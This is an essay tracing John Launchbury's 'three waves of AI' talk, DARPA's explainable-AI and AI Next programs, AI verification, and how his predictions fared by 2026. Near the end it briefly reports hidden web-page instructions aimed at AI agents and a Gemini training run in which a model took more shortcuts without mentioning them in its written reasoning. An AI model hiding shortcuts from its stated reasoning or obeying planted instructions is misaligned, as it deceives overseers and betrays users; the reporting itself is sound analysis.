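Launchbury illustrated the third wave with a cat and a handwritten digit. If someone could ask a second-wave system why it had labelled a picture "cat", he said, the answer would be that its calculation gave "cat" the highest probability. He wanted a system that could point to the ears, paws and fur. On 10 August 2016, his office had already asked researchers for proposals on this problem in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), and a version of the cat appears in Gunning's slides about the resulting program.

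But a list of features may not explain a system's decision. A system could learn to produce the words "fur, whiskers and claws" for every cat while basing its decision on the sofa in the background. Gunning's plan partly addressed this objection. The program would ask users whether they found an explanation clear, and would also test whether it helped them predict what the system would do next and do their own task better.

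Launchbury used handwriting as an example of learning from less data. He said a second-wave system needs 50,000 or 100,000 examples to become good at reading handwriting, and joked that he would get bored teaching his child anything that many times. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, cover all ten digits. That is about 6,000 images per digit, still far more than the one or two examples he thought a person might need.

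He then described a system that needs only one or two examples because it has a model of how a hand moves across the page. Shown an unclear digit, it compares the movements that make a 4 with those that make a 9. He named no source, but the description closely fits *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015) by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum. They collected 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. Their model learned how people generally draw from 30 of the alphabets, which included recordings of the pen strokes.

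They tested it on alphabets that were not in its training data. In each trial the model got one image of a new character and had to find the same character, in another person's handwriting, among 20 from that alphabet. It worked out which strokes had probably produced the image, then how easily the same strokes, with normal variation, could have produced each candidate. Random guessing would give an error rate of 95%.

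| Who or what chose | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Stroke model | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network trained to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Standard deep neural network | 13.5% |

This is the best evidence in the talk that something other than a bigger second-wave system might be worth building. But the researchers had trained the model on many other characters before it learned a new one from a single example, and they had built the idea of a pen stroke into it by hand. Building in that idea fits Launchbury's argument, since he wanted to combine handcrafted knowledge with learning, but it also shows how hard the method would be to extend. People know how a pen produces a 4, but nobody had a comparably simple account of how the world produces a photograph of a cat. Gunning's slides, from late 2017 or after, still list learning from one example among the "remaining challenges".

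Launchbury hoped that third-wave systems would learn the structure of such models for themselves, then use them to perceive, reason and make decisions, and perhaps eventually to abstract. He admitted that this would take "a whole lot of work", and he gave no dates. Several of his claims are nonetheless definite enough for later events to test:

- Systems trained statistically have little ability to reason. Success on long, unfamiliar problems in logic or mathematics would count against this.
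- They cannot carry knowledge from one domain into a very different one. A single trained system that did well across many unrelated tasks would count against it.
- They need tens of thousands of examples to learn a task. A system that picked up a new task from a few examples would be a counterexample, although one would have to ask how much it had learned beforehand.
- They make bizarre individual errors despite good averages, and attackers can cause such errors on purpose. This would stop being true if the errors became rare and the attacks stopped working.
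- They cannot explain their decisions. To refute this, a system would have to give reasons that matched what had actually determined its answer.
- Handcrafted rules and statistical learning "by themselves are not going to be sufficient". This is the hardest to test, because if a large neural network did learn to reason, a defender of the scheme could reply that it must have built explanatory models internally and so belonged to the third wave. The claim has content only if the waves differ in how engineers build the systems, in which case a network that gained all four abilities mainly through more data and training would refute it.

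## Return to Galois and the later record of the three waves, 2017 to 2026

### "Assuring AI"

In 2017 Launchbury prepared one keynote on the problem of unreliable AI for two conferences of people who prove software correct. The biography accompanying his *Keynote Presentation* (2017) for the first, a conference on high-confidence software, still listed him at DARPA. By 5 September, when he spoke at the second, a functional programming conference in Oxford, he was chief scientist of Galois. In the abstract of *Assuring AI* (2017), he called it ironic that ordinary systems software was becoming possible to verify just as people wanted to verify AI. He asked how anyone could verify face recognition "when it is not clear even how to state a correctness property".

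A verification tool needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) calls these S, E and Φ. The tool returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. For a sorting program, S is the code, E is every list that somebody might feed it, and Φ is the requirement about order and contents. For a face recogniser, S is available, because a trained network is a long but exact calculation. E is everything a camera might capture. Φ is the hardest to specify, because a proof tool can't check "says yes when the picture shows a face" until someone defines a face in terms of pixels, and such a definition would largely remove the need for the network.

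Weaker properties are easier to write down, such as the property that small changes to a particular picture never change its label. The toy network computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and puts x in class A when the result is above 0.5. Every x within 0.3 of +1 lands in class A, because any such x lies between 0.7 and 1.3, so the first term equals x, the second is 0, and the sum is above 0.5. This proof covers infinitely many inputs. With a margin of 0.6 the claim is false, and x = 0.45 is a counterexample. A similar proof could guarantee that no tiny change to one particular picture of a panda changes its label to gibbon. But it assumes the original label is correct, and it covers only pictures very close to one that somebody has already labelled.

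*ICFP / FSCD day 2* (dorchard, 2017) gives the fullest account of Launchbury's own remedies, though dorchard, who was in the Oxford audience, warns that the notes may contain mistakes. Launchbury's main proposal was to build third-wave systems and apply the assurance argument to their contextual model. If a system reads digits using a model of pen strokes, engineers can at least inspect its assumptions about a 4. He also wanted people to be able to express their intentions in several ways, because every real specification is partial. Nobody can say in full how to drive a car, for example.

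His other example was helicopter control code. Engineers can generate it from a physical model of the aircraft, but the result is not very nice to fly. Launchbury suggested fixing the structure of the code and using feedback from the real aircraft to tune it, with safety ranked above learning. This looks like the most practical of his ideas, provided someone can prove the structure safe for every setting the tuning could produce.

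Perception is a weak point of the contextual model. If a car's vision system classifies a cyclist as a shadow, the car can reason faultlessly from there and still hit the cyclist. Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object, which is much easier than defining a cyclist. A proof that the vehicle meets this requirement still rests on assumptions about its surroundings, so they wanted the vehicle to monitor those assumptions as it drove, though this helps only when it can detect that one has failed.

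In *Artificial Intelligence at ICFP*, Ścibior (2017), a doctoral student working between machine learning and programming languages, liked the talk. He had often heard machine-learning researchers call the problem important, but had "yet to see any feasible solutions". Eight years later, Mike Dodds of Galois argued in *Specifications Don't Exist* that the problem goes well beyond AI. He imagines aliens who demand a formally verified compiler, which humanity could deliver at absurd expense. They then demand a verified web browser, and humanity is doomed because nobody can say precisely what a browser is. Dodds thinks compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels, the great successes of formal verification, are a "tiny and very unrepresentative niche", which would make face recognition an extreme case of a common difficulty.

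### Tangram Flex and Galois's work on AI

When Launchbury rejoined Galois, the company said he would bring government and industry leaders together to improve the security of existing vehicles and other machines, and lead its work with companies that wanted mathematical guarantees for their software. These stated aims had little to do with AI.

In August 2018 Galois announced Tangram Flex, with Launchbury as chief technology officer, according to Intelligence Community News' *Galois spins out systems re-engineering company Tangram Flex*. The company, Galois's fourth spin-off, works on code that lets parts of military systems exchange messages when they weren't designed to work together. That December, Galois reported that Hale Capital Partners had invested $4.5 million in Tangram Flex.

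The company's language, Flex, describes message formats and the translations between them. In *Flex*, Launchbury (2026) traces the language to two DARPA programs: HACMS, whose methods needed too many specialists, and SoSITE, which connected different military platforms. SoSITE's main idea was to chain translations. Translating directly between every pair of ten message formats requires 90 translators, counting each direction separately. Using one of the ten as a shared format requires only 18, but translations through it lose any information it can't represent.

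Launchbury made Flex openly available in February 2026. He suggests giving a language model an existing interface document, having it draft the Flex specification, and then validating the draft. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable model. Validation can catch a missing field or a mismatched type, but it is less likely to catch a mix-up between height above sea level and height above the ground, since both are just numbers. Launchbury, who was promoting the product, also reports that one customer got working code in days instead of months.

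DARPA's 2022 biography, *Dr. John Launchbury*, still listed him as chief technology officer of Tangram Flex. Matt Naveau had the job by October 2024, according to Tangram Flex's *The Framework*. The company remains in business. HigherGov's *FA875020D1000 FA875025FB011* records a June 2025 Air Force Research Laboratory order worth up to $17.2 million over five years, and Tangram Flex's *Assured integration for defense systems* advertises engineering services as well as tools. Galois now lists Launchbury as its chief scientist.

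Galois now does a lot of AI work, but it credits the research to people other than Launchbury. Galois' *2025 Year in Review* (2025) describes Galwagent, a group of language-model agents that automates engineering workflows, and experiments in writing proofs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Galois' *AI + formal methods* also describes verifying old VPN software and translating ordinary documents into formal specifications. Galois gives no success rates for any of these projects.

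*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, which Sourya Dey of Galois presented with Michael Robinson and Tony Chiang at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, bears on Launchbury's 2017 talk. A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. They concluded that these points don't form the smooth surfaces Launchbury used to explain neural networks. This makes his explanation a less reliable guide to language models, which have since become the most prominent kind of AI, but it doesn't refute him, because he was talking about data from the natural world, such as photographs.

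### What DARPA did with the third wave

DARPA built a funding campaign on the scheme after Launchbury had left. In September 2018 its director, Steven Walker, announced AI Next, a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion. The money was for "new and existing programs", so not all of it was new spending. DARPA said more than 20 of its programs were already trying to get beyond second-wave methods. The campaign's goals ranged from common-sense reasoning to vetting people for security clearances within a week. Walker argued that training a second-wave system meant covering every eventuality, which he called "ultimately impossible". The campaign is now complete. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* page lists its aims but no overall results.

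The Explainable AI program, which began in Launchbury's office, has a better record. Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek (2021) reviewed it in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*. Gunning and Turek had managed the program, so this is again partly the sponsor's account. Research teams built systems that explained their decisions, then ran experiments to see whether the explanations helped people. Users preferred decisions with explanations to decisions alone, but the explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to be useful. The effort of understanding the explanations could also make people do worse.

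Explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong. That is encouraging for Launchbury's argument, since he wanted explanations partly to catch individual mistakes. But a person can find an explanation useful even if it leaves out what determined the answer, so these experiments don't settle whether the explanations were true.

A later program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), comes closer to the third wave as Launchbury described it. DARPA announced the program in 2022, with the aim of combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which works on explicit facts and rules. The agency planned to test this on an autonomous system that would map activity in a crowded city. No comparable assessment of ANSR's results is known, so the program is evidence of what DARPA thought AI still lacked, but not yet evidence of a solution.

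### The claims in 2026

Launchbury's claim that statistical systems can barely reason has held up worst. In Oxford, he gave them 1 for reasoning, against 3 for handcrafted systems. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s, and solving it took more than minimal reasoning. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Both come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

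Launchbury's claim about moving between domains has also failed, at least for practical purposes. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. Because the general models were trained on a large share of the world's writing, including biology, this may reflect breadth of training rather than transfer between domains. Even so, it contradicts the prediction that such systems would stay confined to narrow tasks.

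*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, a language model trained on about 300 billion tokens. The researchers then gave it new tasks by putting a few examples, typically between ten and a hundred, into its input, without changing its weights. It did reasonably well on many of them. Launchbury was therefore wrong that a statistical system needs 50,000 examples for each new task once it has been trained, but right that the initial training takes far more data than a child ever sees. The stroke model that he seems to have admired also had prior training.

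"Statistically impressive, but individually unreliable" still describes some systems rather well. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). That average is much better than anything Launchbury could have cited in 2017, but the cars still make odd mistakes. California barred them from freeways that same month after several had driven into a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

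Deliberate attacks have continued too, though their form has changed. An attacker can now hide instructions in a web page, hoping that an AI agent will read and follow them. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote of its own web browser that it did not expect this problem ever to be fully solved.

The record on explanation is mixed. Current models can write out their reasoning at length, which a picture classifier of 2017 could not, but the written reasoning may leave out what matters. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

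The accident made the problem worse, so the 36.4% figure can't be applied to models in general. But more than a tenth of the shortcuts went unmentioned even before the accident. The list of a cat's features that Launchbury hoped for could be incomplete in the same way.

### Did the third wave arrive?

Launchbury's last claim was that handcrafted rules and statistical learning would not be enough by themselves. On one reading of the record, learning was enough. AI companies trained bigger networks on more data, then trained them further on problems whose answers software could check, and the networks began to reason. Nobody wrote down a model of how the world produces a photograph of a cat, as researchers had done with pen strokes. On this reading, the third wave was a reasonable but wrong guess about what AI would need.

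The other reading is that the third wave is already here, in systems that combine learning with search or with proof checkers, which are highly handcrafted software. Some evidence suggests that Launchbury would have accepted this reading early on. Prabhakar had put AlphaGo in the second wave, but dorchard's notes call it a "wave3-like system" because it added search to neural networks. That remark is in brackets and may be the note-taker's own.

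Proof checkers address the unreliability that worried Launchbury. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, because language models are getting good at writing proofs that very few people know how to write. Suppose a model's attempts at a proof succeed one time in ten, independently of one another. The chance that all of 50 attempts fail is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The checker rejects the failed attempts, so the user gets a correct proof more than 99% of the time from a model that is usually wrong. The checker can't determine whether the theorem was the right one to prove, and there is still no theorem to prove for a face recogniser.

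The first reading seems better as an account of where the ability to reason came from. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer on 49. These were calculations rather than formal proofs. The second reading is better about trust, because a proof checker gives people a reason to accept a particular answer without relying on the model's average accuracy. That is close to what Launchbury wanted from contextual models. The scheme's claim would become untestable if its defenders replied that large networks contain explanatory models somewhere inside them.

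A more hostile view is that the scheme was mainly a way to ask for money. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied US Defense Department calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. They found a recurring "one small problem" pattern, in which the department praises the progress so far and then cites a remaining limitation as the reason for more funding. AI Next fits the pattern closely. In its announcement, DARPA credits itself with shaping the first two waves, lists what second-wave systems still can't do, and presents $2 billion as the way to a third.

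The best reply is that an agency can have an interest in naming a problem and still be right about it. Researchers outside DARPA had found adversarial examples before Launchbury used the panda, and Waymo's and Google's results show that strange errors and incomplete explanations have outlasted the campaign. Funding research on such problems is DARPA's job. The criticism is stronger against the idea that the third wave needed DARPA. Commercial laboratories produced the mathematics and protein results that made Launchbury's claims outdated, and DARPA does not claim credit for them on its AI Next page.
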